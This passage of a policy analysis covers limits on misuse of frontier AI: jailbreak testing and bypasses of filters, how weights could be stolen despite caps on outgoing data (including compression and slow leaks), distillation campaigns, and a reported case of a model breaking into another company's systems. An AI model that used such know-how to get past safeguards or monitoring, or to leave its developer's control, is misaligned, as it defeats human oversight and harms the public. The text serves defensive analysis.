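Once a request comes from an account in good standing, blocking misuse depends on the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has the longest public record of trying to break them. It looks in particular for universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of forbidden help rather than one kind of answer.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. For some kinds of malicious request, the institute's experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as to jailbreak another released six months earlier, but they still found weaknesses in every system they tested. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who leads the institute's attack team, describes a six-month improvement in which the time needed for a jailbreak rose from 10 minutes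 to seven hours, about 40 times as long.

Protection varied by subject. Davies reports that getting help with biological misuse took five hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak, and scores on capability tests accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes the gains to developers' engineering work on safeguards, so a developer that skips this work can release a very capable model that is easy to jailbreak.

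In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that could generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that Davies's team had got hacking advice from the newest version of ChatGPT in about six hours. In a demonstration for the article, another system at first refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture, then gave a full recipe after thousands of automated prompts.

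Anthropic's tests of Fable 5 had better results for the defence. The table sets them beside the AISI's.

| Test | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, earlier and later model | 10 minutes, then 7 hours | Jailbreaks of both |
| AISI, ChatGPT, reported May 2026 | About 6 hours | Hacking advice |
| Fable 5, paid search by outsiders | More than 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Fable 5, AISI's first look | A brief period | Progress towards a universal jailbreak |
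| Fable 5, an outside partner's test | Single requests, with and without 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful answers |

The 1,000 hours of searching provide only limited reassurance. If universal jailbreaks turned up at random, once every 330 hours on average, a 1,000-hour search would still find none about 5% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, the result therefore shows only that these searchers need more than about 330 hours on average to find one. That is about two months' work for one person, which a criminal group or an intelligence service could easily pay for. More skilled attackers might need less time, as the AISI's early progress suggests.

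Single requests are the easiest kind to block, but real attackers can spread their work over a long conversation. Anthropic writes that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible. It says it aims to make finding one slow and expensive enough that it can catch the attacker before the method is widely used.

### The bypass that Amazon found

Within days of Fable's release, Amazon's researchers found a way past one of its filters. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Fable identified several software flaws it should have declined to look for, and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of the findings and on 12 June ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

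Anthropic thought the order was disproportionate. It tested weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and several of its own, and found that they could identify the same flaws and that every one could produce the same demonstration. By its account, Amazon had bypassed only the outer margin of a filter that Anthropic had deliberately made too broad, and had reached no capability unique to Fable. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but comparing Fable with other models is the right test, because restricting a model does little good if the same help is freely available from others.

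Anthropic then trained a new filter, which blocks the method in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The government lifted the order on 30 June.

The dispute arose partly because the industry had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed to score each one on four points:

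- how far it takes the user beyond what other tools already offer
- how many kinds of harmful task it works for
- how much skill and effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily an attacker can find it

Amazon's method would score low on the first of these if Anthropic's comparison is correct. A universal jailbreak would score high on all four if somebody had posted it online and it worked on the first try against a model that no other model matched.

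### The cost of a cautious filter

Anthropic set Fable's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, to reduce the chance of missing a dangerous one. At launch they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate varied widely between users. Most requests about biology or chemistry went to the weaker model, so a biologist could lose much of the benefit of Fable while a novelist might never see a notice. The new filter that followed Amazon's report flags more innocent requests during routine programming.

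*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure both kinds of mistake in biology. The researchers wrote 542 test questions and sorted them by danger. The most dangerous 249 cover topics such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens, and a model should refuse to answer them for any ordinary user. Another 149 cover research that has legitimate uses but could help an attacker, such as general methods for engineering viruses. The remaining 144 are harmless or close to the boundary, and a model should always answer them. Marshall and colleagues observe that some models freely give out high-risk information while others refuse ordinary science.

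For the middle group of questions, they recommend that models answer verified researchers and refuse everybody else. The right response to these questions depends on who is asking, so no filter can determine it from the text alone. A developer that cannot tell a virologist from an impostor must either refuse both or help both.

### What happens after a thousand attempts

Identity checks and filters also depend on each other because a filter is more likely to fail the more attempts a person can make. Suppose a filter stops 99.9% of attempts to get forbidden help, and that each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This is 63% for 1,000 attempts, but only 1% if the developer closes the account after ten.

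But the attacker may have more than one account. The next table gives the chance of at least one success when each account allows ten attempts before it closes.

| Share of attempts the filter stops | 1 account | 10 accounts | 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

With 100 accounts, the attacker is back to 1,000 attempts and a 63% chance of succeeding. A filter that lets through a tenth as much protects about as well as an identity check that leaves the attacker with a tenth as many accounts. If a new account takes only an email address and five dollars, 100 of them cost $500 and closing them achieves little. It is very hard to get 100 accounts if each requires a different person's passport and a plausible employer.

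A strict identity check can't make up for a poor filter, though. If the filter stops only 90% of attempts, an attacker has a 65% chance of getting past it at least once before the developer closes the first account. The only protection left is to keep the attacker from getting an account at all, and the reported Mythos intrusion suggests that developers can't count on doing that.

Closing accounts after ten attempts is also hard because the developer has to know which requests are attempts. If Fable's filters trigger in close to 5% of sessions, an average user who opens 200 sessions will set them off about ten times without meaning any harm. A security researcher or biologist will reach ten much sooner. If one session in 100,000 is hostile, the filters would flag about 5,000 harmless sessions for every hostile one. The thalidomide programme had a milder problem with false positives, and a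 second test could settle each case. AI developers can't interview thousands of users to find one attacker, so they have to look for patterns, such as repeated rewording of the same forbidden request, before they close an account.

The calculation's weakest assumption is that attempts are independent, which can make its estimates too high or too low. An attacker who sends the same blocked request a thousand times will probably be blocked every time, so simple repetition works less well than the table suggests. A skilled attacker learns from each refusal and changes the next attempt, so the chance of success rises as the attempts continue. The AISI's experts spend their seven hours searching for a weakness rather than making random attempts, and so far they have found one in every system they have tested.

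An attacker could also develop a jailbreak on a throwaway account or on a model with looser rules, since jailbreaks sometimes work on more than one model. If they used a carefully obtained account only once the method was ready, the ten-attempt limit would hardly matter.

Once an attacker has a universal jailbreak, it will probably keep working, for them and for anyone they share it with, until the developer fixes the flaw. A filter that stops 99.9% of attempts on average may still stop almost none that use one particular method, and the average doesn't show whether such a method exists. The table therefore shows how the two checks combine, but it is a poor estimate of the risk from any real attacker.

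Several developers' access controls can also fail in combination, even when each works fairly well alone. Marshall and colleagues warn that an attacker can ask several models the same question and combine the parts of the answer that each one provides. When one company closes a person's account, that person can still use accounts elsewhere unless the companies share what they know.

### Logs and the power to cut off access

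Despite these weaknesses, hosting gives a developer powers that no drug manufacturer has. The developer can record every request and answer, and so can see what a user asked for, whereas the thalidomide register records only how many capsules a patient collected.

Anthropic now keeps all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and comparable models for 30 days, including traffic that comes through other companies' clouds. It does this to find new jailbreaks, as well as attacks spread over several requests that look innocent individually. The drawback for customers is that Anthropic also stores any confidential code or business plans they send. Anthropic says it will not train models on the data, logs every time an employee looks at it, and deletes nearly all of it after the 30 days.

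When an investigator finds a successful jailbreak, the developer can also search its logs for other accounts that used the same method, close them and train a filter against the method, as Anthropic did after Amazon's report. Every user of the hosted model gets the new filter at once, whereas a new warning label on thalidomide doesn't reach patients in Brazil who still have old packets.

The June order showed that a developer can withdraw a hosted model much faster than a company can recall a drug. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June. Anthropic announced the same day that it was removing both models from all its customers. It said hundreds of millions of people had access to the commercial model.

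The same episode showed how crude Anthropic's identity check was. The government had ordered the company to cut off only foreign nationals, who included some of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell a user's nationality as requests came in, so it cut off everybody. Americans lost access for more than two weeks, as did most of the defenders whom Glasswing was supposed to help. The government let a set of American organisations back into Mythos 5 on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. A thalidomide pharmacist can refuse one patient because the register records the relevant facts about each patient, but a developer with less detailed records may have to serve either everyone or no one.

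A developer cannot take back an answer its model has already given. Closing an account limits what an attacker can get next, so it helps most when an attack needs many steps and the developer catches it early.

### The pause of November 2026

In June Anthropic judged its filters strong enough for the general release of Fable 5, but by November it had decided they were not strong enough for what came next. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports the decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay on the case for slowing AI development. He argues that whether attackers can misuse a model depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. He proposes American legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, give outside evaluators a place inside the companies, and limit the pace of development.

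Amodei also says that Anthropic, without waiting for a law, had already paused the general release of new frontier models (its most capable ones) until it could improve its misuse filters. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying that the filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause delayed some launches. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also reports the pause.

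The six weeks in Johnson's headline refer to a delay in training Anthropic's next model, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The pause in general release is a separate decision that depends on the filters rather than a fixed date. Anthropic had also restricted its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls.

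A filter that works as well as it did in June can still become inadequate, because each jailbreak now gives an attacker the help of a stronger model. Better vetting cannot compensate for this in a general release, because the developer knows little about its customers. Anthropic therefore has to improve the filters before it releases the new models to the public, which delays access for the many people who would have used them harmlessly.

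## Copying and stealing model weights

Identity checks and filters protect a hosted model only while its weights stay on the developer's computers. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without either.

If thieves take a pallet of thalidomide, the manufacturer can discover the loss at the next stock count, work out how many capsules are missing and warn pharmacies about the batch. But someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. The developer's service runs as usual, and the only trace may be an unread log entry. The copy works exactly as well as the original, and the thief can pass on further copies.

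### The cost of a copy and the cost of using it

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Copying the trained weights costs almost nothing by comparison, since it takes only a drive or a network connection.

Using the copy costs money. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A thousand tokens is about 750 words, so $78 million would pay for more than 11 trillion words. Prices have changed since 2024, but the gap is still vast.

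The thief also needs suitable computers. If a model has a trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) and each takes up one byte, the file is one terabyte. All of it must fit in fast memory for the model to answer at a useful speed. That requires a server with about eight high-end AI chips, which the thief could buy for hundreds of thousands of dollars or rent by the hour.

One server is enough for a small group that wants help with a single weapon or break-in. A thief running thousands of hacking agents at once would need many more servers, and the company renting them out might ask what they were for. Using stolen thalidomide takes no equipment, so in this respect the AI developer is slightly better off than the drug company. But the cost of servers mainly limits the scale of misuse, and a government could easily afford it.

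### How long a terabyte takes to leave

The size of the file also gives the developer some protection. A 1-gigabit-per-second connection, which many offices have, can move a one-terabyte file in about 2.2 hours. At 10 megabits per second, the transfer takes about 9.3 days. Even after breaking in, a thief on the slower connection would have to keep sending data for more than a week without anybody noticing.

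Developers can exploit this by capping how much data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Anthropic announced its first caps in May 2025, along with a system that can block unusual outgoing traffic. It expected eventually to set the limits low enough that its security team would probably notice a theft before the thief had the whole file, even if the thief had taken over much of its network. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, however they broke in.

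*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple model of whether a developer notices a theft before it finishes. If the developer has the same chance *p* of noticing the theft each day, a theft that takes *T* days goes unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)ᵀ. The next table applies this to the one-terabyte file, both at full size and compressed to a tenth of its size, using an invented 5% chance of detection per day.

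| Speed of the leak | Time for the whole file | Chance nobody notices | Time for the compressed file | Chance nobody notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | over 99% | 13 minutes | nearly 100% |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 62% | 22 hours | 95% |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 1% | 9.3 days | 62% |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | nearly zero | 93 days | 1% |

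Compressing the weights to a tenth of their size cancels out a cap ten times as strict. Brown, Rivera and colleagues found that a thief could probably compress them by 16 to 100 times, which would cut the time needed for a theft from months to days. Companies compress their own models less because they need them to run efficiently. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it with further training, for far less than the original training cost. The researchers confirmed the 16-fold figure on a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, but the 100-fold figure rests on less direct evidence from larger models.

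The table also assumes that a slow leak is as easy to notice as a fast one, which probably overstates the developer's chance of catching a slow one. If a leak of 1 megabit per second looked so ordinary that the daily chance of detection fell to 0.1%, a thief would have a 91% chance of getting the whole file in 93 days. But the model loses value while the thief waits. Anthropic expected rivals to match Mythos Preview within six to 18 months, so a theft that took two and a half years would hardly be worth the trouble.

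A cap on outgoing data can't be lower than what customers need. Brown, Rivera and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. For 100 million users that is 3 terabytes a day, three times the size of the weights, so a cap on the whole service would achieve little. A cap on each group of servers can be much stricter. A group that serves 10,000 users has to send only 300 megabytes of text a day, and at that rate copying the 1-terabyte weights would take nine years. But if each of those users watched an hour of generated video a day, at roughly a gigabyte an hour, the group would have to send 10 terabytes a day.

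The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about such caps. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate customers, while others thought them ineffective and impossible to apply without severe disruption. The first view fits the arithmetic better for text, and the second fits better for video.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests that developers could make the caps stricter by compressing their models' answers. Text compresses better than weights do, so a developer can lower the cap by more than a thief can shrink the stolen weights. For the most capable models, the paper proposes having the strong model only answer very short questions from a weaker one, which writes the full reply to the customer. Very little data would then need to leave the computers that hold the strong model.

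None of this stops someone from carrying the weights out of the building on a terabyte drive. To guard against that, a developer has to limit who can get near the weights and what they can bring.

### RAND's security levels

RAND's report introduced the security levels that AI companies and policy researchers now refer to. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. They sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and defined a security level (SL) for each. A system at a given level should usually stop attackers of the corresponding class and all weaker ones.

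| Level | Strongest attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor logins, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups, terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that makes copying the weights difficult, checks on insiders, two independent layers of security |
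| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, in their standard operations | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in the few operations they care about most | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, eight layers |

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which turns SL5 into requirements for data centres, appeared only in May 2026.

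RAND's experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some wanted to give at most a few dozen people access to the weights, while others considered such a reduction unnecessary or unworkable. Because experts don't agree on what SL4 requires, a company's claim to have reached it is harder to assess than a claim to have reached SL2.

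Weights are easier to protect than the research know-how behind a model, because they are a file that a company can lock away. RAND's later report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* covers that know-how, which is scattered across code, documents and people's heads. An employee can pass some of it on in a brief conversation.

### What Anthropic says it can stop

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which belongs to a different scale from RAND's. The company listed more than 100 security controls, including the caps on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve any access to the weights. In its report on the standard, Anthropic conceded that the first version would "almost certainly not be perfect".

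The controls mainly target sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic's policy at the time required the weights to be "highly protected against non-state attackers". This covered criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees, as well as state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten non-state groups with similar resources, and insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. RAND's SL3 includes insiders, so the 2025 standard was weaker on that point.

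Anthropic justified leaving out the strongest attackers by arguing that the model should add little to the harm they could already do. That is reasonable for a state that has its own weapons laboratories and hackers, but only if the state keeps the stolen model to itself, and governments sometimes lose control of what they hold. In 2017 hackers published attack tools that had come from the US National Security Agency, and the WannaCry attack used one of them to infect about 200,000 computers in 150 countries. If a state stole a model and then lost control of its copy, criminals who could not break into Anthropic themselves could still get the model.

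Anthropic revised the policy in early 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that Anthropic's security must now protect against insiders, and that Anthropic recommends the whole industry guard against them, including the chief executive, naming RAND's SL4. But a recommendation to the industry is weaker than a promise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now thinks some of its earlier commitments, such as one to a RAND security level, make sense only if other companies match them, since it could otherwise fall behind.

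Amodei wants the law to close this gap. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compares AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, and proposes requiring developers of advanced models to meet strong security standards for their weights, test their defences regularly and work with the government against major attackers. Security was also one of his reasons for delaying the training of Anthropic's next model in November.

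Outsiders can check very little of this. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says companies do not publicly state which of RAND's levels they have reached. The speaker adds that researchers sometimes still had weights on their own laptops, although this was becoming less common. A forgotten copy can be stolen even if the company guards its main data centre very well.

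### Leaks and thefts so far

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and supplied the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and copies spread across the internet. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, which take up 130 gigabytes at two bytes each. An ordinary home connection of 100 megabits per second can download that in about three hours.

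Like the thalidomide programme, Meta checked applicants and then gave them the product itself. But with LLaMA, one leak was enough to supply everybody.

RAND counts the LLaMA leak as an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time, and considers a leak from the French company Mistral arguably another. Mistral's chief executive confirmed in January 2024 that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of one of Mistral's older models. As with LLaMA, the developer had already shared the weights outside the company before they leaked.

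Hackers broke into Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers, in autumn 2026. On 6 October the company discovered that somebody was misusing its internal credentials. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that investigators blamed a well-known criminal group that was after money. On 23 October attackers broke into an outside cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and a day later they used that access to run their own program on those machines.

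The attackers got billing records and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to a Fireworks notice quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The secrets are digital keys that open accounts and systems. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, specifies that the incomplete models were customers' weights. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report, calls them unfinished, so they may have been models still in training rather than fragments of finished ones. None of these reports suggests that the attackers got a leading developer's model. The Taiwanese and Chinese reports both connect the attack to the trade in stolen model access, so the attackers were probably after the keys.

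Fireworks also took a long time to find out what it had lost. In its first notice, it reported no sign that anybody had accessed customers' models or datasets. On 9 November it announced that somebody had, and Claims Journal traces that access to the break-in Fireworks had discovered in early October. Fireworks needed a month and an outside security firm to detect the loss, whereas a drug wholesaler would have noticed a missing pallet sooner and without outside help.

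Unlike a drug, a model might also act to leave the place where it is stored. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that a model OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

### What the lack of a known theft can show

Nobody appears to have publicly reported the theft of a leading developer's complete weights from its own computers. This is more reassuring about criminals than about states. Criminals usually sell, publish or ransom what they steal, which would probably attract attention. A state has good reason to keep a theft secret, because the developer might otherwise find the weakness and fix it. RAND notes that most campaigns by the most advanced hackers run for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the public never learned of the vast majority of the best-resourced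 state attacks they knew about.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that criminals have stolen such a model, and expects a criminal theft to become public 80% of the time. If no theft has been reported, their estimate should fall to 17%. If they also start at 50% for theft by a state, but expect such a theft to become public only 10% of the time, their estimate should fall only to 47%.

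Brown, Rivera and colleagues tested hiding a mark in a model's weights that identifies its owner, to make a theft easier to prove. They found the mark cheap and fairly hard to remove, and the most promising of the three defences they examined. Mistral's leaked model carried such a mark. But like the batch number on a packet of thalidomide, the mark helps only if someone finds the copy and examines it, and a state that runs a stolen model on its own computers never has to let anyone do that.

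## Reproducing a restricted capability without the weights

A rival can reproduce what a restricted model does without obtaining its weights. It can train its own model on the restricted model's answers, or develop the same ability through its own research. Guards and data caps stop neither, because the developer sells the answers and the independent research happens at another organization.

### From questions to a trained rival

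In distillation, researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. Suppose a company wants its model to get better at repairing faulty programs. It would go about it roughly like this:

1. The company collects tens of thousands of faulty programs, or has a model write them.
2. It sends each one to the teacher and saves the answer, with as much of the reasoning as the teacher will show.
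3. It runs the repaired programs and throws away the answers that don't work.
4. It trains the student on the rest. For each task, training adjusts the student's weights so that the next word of the teacher's answer becomes a little more probable, then does the same for the word after that.
5. It tests the student on new programs, sees where it still fails, and goes back to the teacher with more questions of that kind.

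The student has usually already had its general training, so the extra training is cheap. Quanta Magazine reports that the NovaSky lab at the University of California, Berkeley, spent less than $450 to train Sky-T1, a reasoning model that did about as well as a much larger open one. The $450 covered only the extra training, because somebody else had already paid to train the model NovaSky started from.

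A teacher model can also grade answers for the student model to learn from. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria so that DeepSeek's own model could learn from the scores. DeepSeek also asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Reasoning is more useful to a distiller than an answer alone, because a student model trained on the steps can learn a method it can use on other problems.

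Distillation works best for abilities that show in the teacher model's answers. TechRepublic's *White House Says China-Linked Actors Tried to ‘Steal American AI’* notes that it reproduces the kind of answers that score well on benchmarks, but the copy may fail on unusual cases or hostile requests. The student model learns little about subjects the distiller never asked about. A student much weaker than its teacher may pick up the teacher's confident manner without its accuracy.

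Distillation copies safeguards poorly. A filter that runs outside the teacher model isn't copied to the student, and a distiller has no reason to keep the teacher's refusals. Anthropic therefore expects copies to have the dangerous abilities without the protections. Anthropic competes with the companies it is describing, but government testers have found weak safeguards in at least one of their models. According to CAISI (2026), GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, will help develop cyberattacks and blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI compared it with. But it resisted jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models, so its difference from the American models may be due as much to what Z.AI chose to block as to distillation.

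### The campaigns against American models

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using Claude anyway, in more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax.

That comes to fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might send in a few weeks. A limit on each account would hardly have slowed the companies, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and thousands of near-identical requests. The resellers made this harder. One ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with its other customers'. The companies also adapted quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected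 nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

The answers probably cost much less than they were worth. If each answer was 2,000 tokens long, the three companies collected about 33 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, that would cost about $500,000, whereas training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million.

The American government made a broader accusation on 8 September 2026. In a joint advisory, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) named six companies. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the fullest account of what each of them allegedly did:

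| Company | Models it allegedly distilled | What it wanted to improve |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, and Grok 4 | R1 and V3, including reasoning, legal work and autonomous tasks |
| Moonshot AI | Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o and others | Kimi K2 and K3, including programming and mathematics |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5 | Customer service and autonomous tasks in Qwen |
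| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini | M2 |
| StepFun | Claude and GPT-5 | Programming and autonomous tasks in Step 4 |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies put the total at billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes them calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

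The companies allegedly sent some requests directly to the American developers' services and others through cloud providers, aggregators and resellers. Aggregators sell access to many models over one connection and strip out information about the customer. The resellers, known as transfer stations, charge a fraction of the official price. StepFun allegedly pooled its employees' subscriptions and shared the work among them. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the system automatically switched to another route if a developer blocked one.

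China rejected the accusations. BNN Bloomberg's *China hits back at U.S. claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, who urged the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to self-reliance. The commerce ministry mainly disputed that distillation was wrong. According to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened to retaliate if the United States acted against Chinese companies. In July, the ministry had said that many American companies distilled Chinese models. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's questions.

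Chen and Li also object that the agencies provided no evidence. The advisory is detailed, but outsiders cannot check the account records behind it. SecureWorld points out that the advisory's phrase "likely with Chinese government awareness" is an inference, and a much weaker claim than saying Beijing directed the campaigns. The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3, arguing that it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But most of the American models they say DeepSeek distilled came out after the original V3, so those models could only have contributed to later versions.

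There is still strong evidence that large-scale distillation happened. Uren (2026) notes in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported such attacks in February, and Google described one that sent 100,000 queries to Gemini. It is much less certain how much of the Chinese models' ability came from distillation. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique and object to the false accounts and broken terms of use. That distinction matters legally, but a restricted capability spreads whether or not the distillation was legitimate.

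The agencies advise developers to make distillation less useful by giving suspected distillers subtly worse answers without telling them. The Next Web objects that any ordinary customer mistaken for a distiller would also get worse answers and have no way to know. A pharmacist who suspected a customer of dealing drugs could refuse to serve him, but she would lose her licence if she secretly gave him weaker capsules.

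### How good the copies are

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mainly Chinese groups of industrial-scale distillation. He conceded that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as quoted by Asia Times. But he argued that they let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. Kratsios had reasons both to overstate and to understate the copies' quality, since better copies make the theft sound more serious but also compete with American products.

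Amodei, whose company has complained the loudest, agrees with him on this point. In a statement Anthropic posted in July, Amodei wrote that distillation cannot give China abilities equal to America's, but can bring it "to within a few months of the US frontier".

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The agencies say Moonshot trained it partly on answers from Claude Fable 5. Fable had been on sale for only about 18 days by then because of the June suspension. If the agencies are right, Moonshot got past both the regional ban and Anthropic's filter for catching distillers, but it could have used the answers only late in training.

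AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The testers judged that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it access. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the shortfall.

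Fable's cybersecurity filters could explain part of it, because a distiller who asks Fable how to exploit a flaw gets an answer from the weaker Opus 4.8 instead. A filter that keeps dangerous answers from the public also keeps them from distillers, unless they can jailbreak it. But it can't hide the general programming and planning skills that Fable shows in harmless answers, and those skills make up much of hacking.

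### Arriving there independently

Even a perfect defence against distillation would leave other developers free to do the research themselves. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* counts both among the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute has seen since it began testing in 2023. Sixteen days is far too short to copy a model and release the result, so OpenAI must already have been developing similar capabilities.

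GPT-5.5 did not fully match Mythos Preview. Chauvin, Barry and colleagues (2026), who combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests for the research group Epoch AI, found Mythos Preview well ahead at writing code that exploits a flaw. But the leading developers use similar chips and methods, and researchers move between them, so it is unsurprising when they reach similar results within months of each other. Followers also benefit from an announcement because they learn from it that the capability is achievable.

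Developers who reproduce a capability later may also need much less computing. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.0. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later, scores 148.2 and used about a tenth of the training computation, by Epoch's estimates. Epoch labels its estimate for GPT-5 speculative. Distillation may also have raised Kimi K2.5's score, so the comparison doesn't show what a developer could achieve without outside help.

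Drug regulators can make an independent manufacturer adopt restrictions comparable to the original maker's, as the FDA did with Natco's generic thalidomide. A developer that matches Mythos's capabilities has no similar duty to copy Anthropic's restrictions, and if it publishes its weights, nobody can impose those restrictions afterwards.

### The gap between closed and open models

An open-weight model with the same ability defeats access restrictions more completely than a rival hosted model does, because the hosted model still has its own accounts and filters. Researchers therefore measure how far the best open models lag behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. They usually take an open model, find the earliest closed model that scored at least as well, and count the months between the two releases.

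Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the group's successive estimates, and AISI and CAISI have made their own:

| Who measured | When | Open model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Best available | Overall | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best since January | Overall | 4 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | 8 months |
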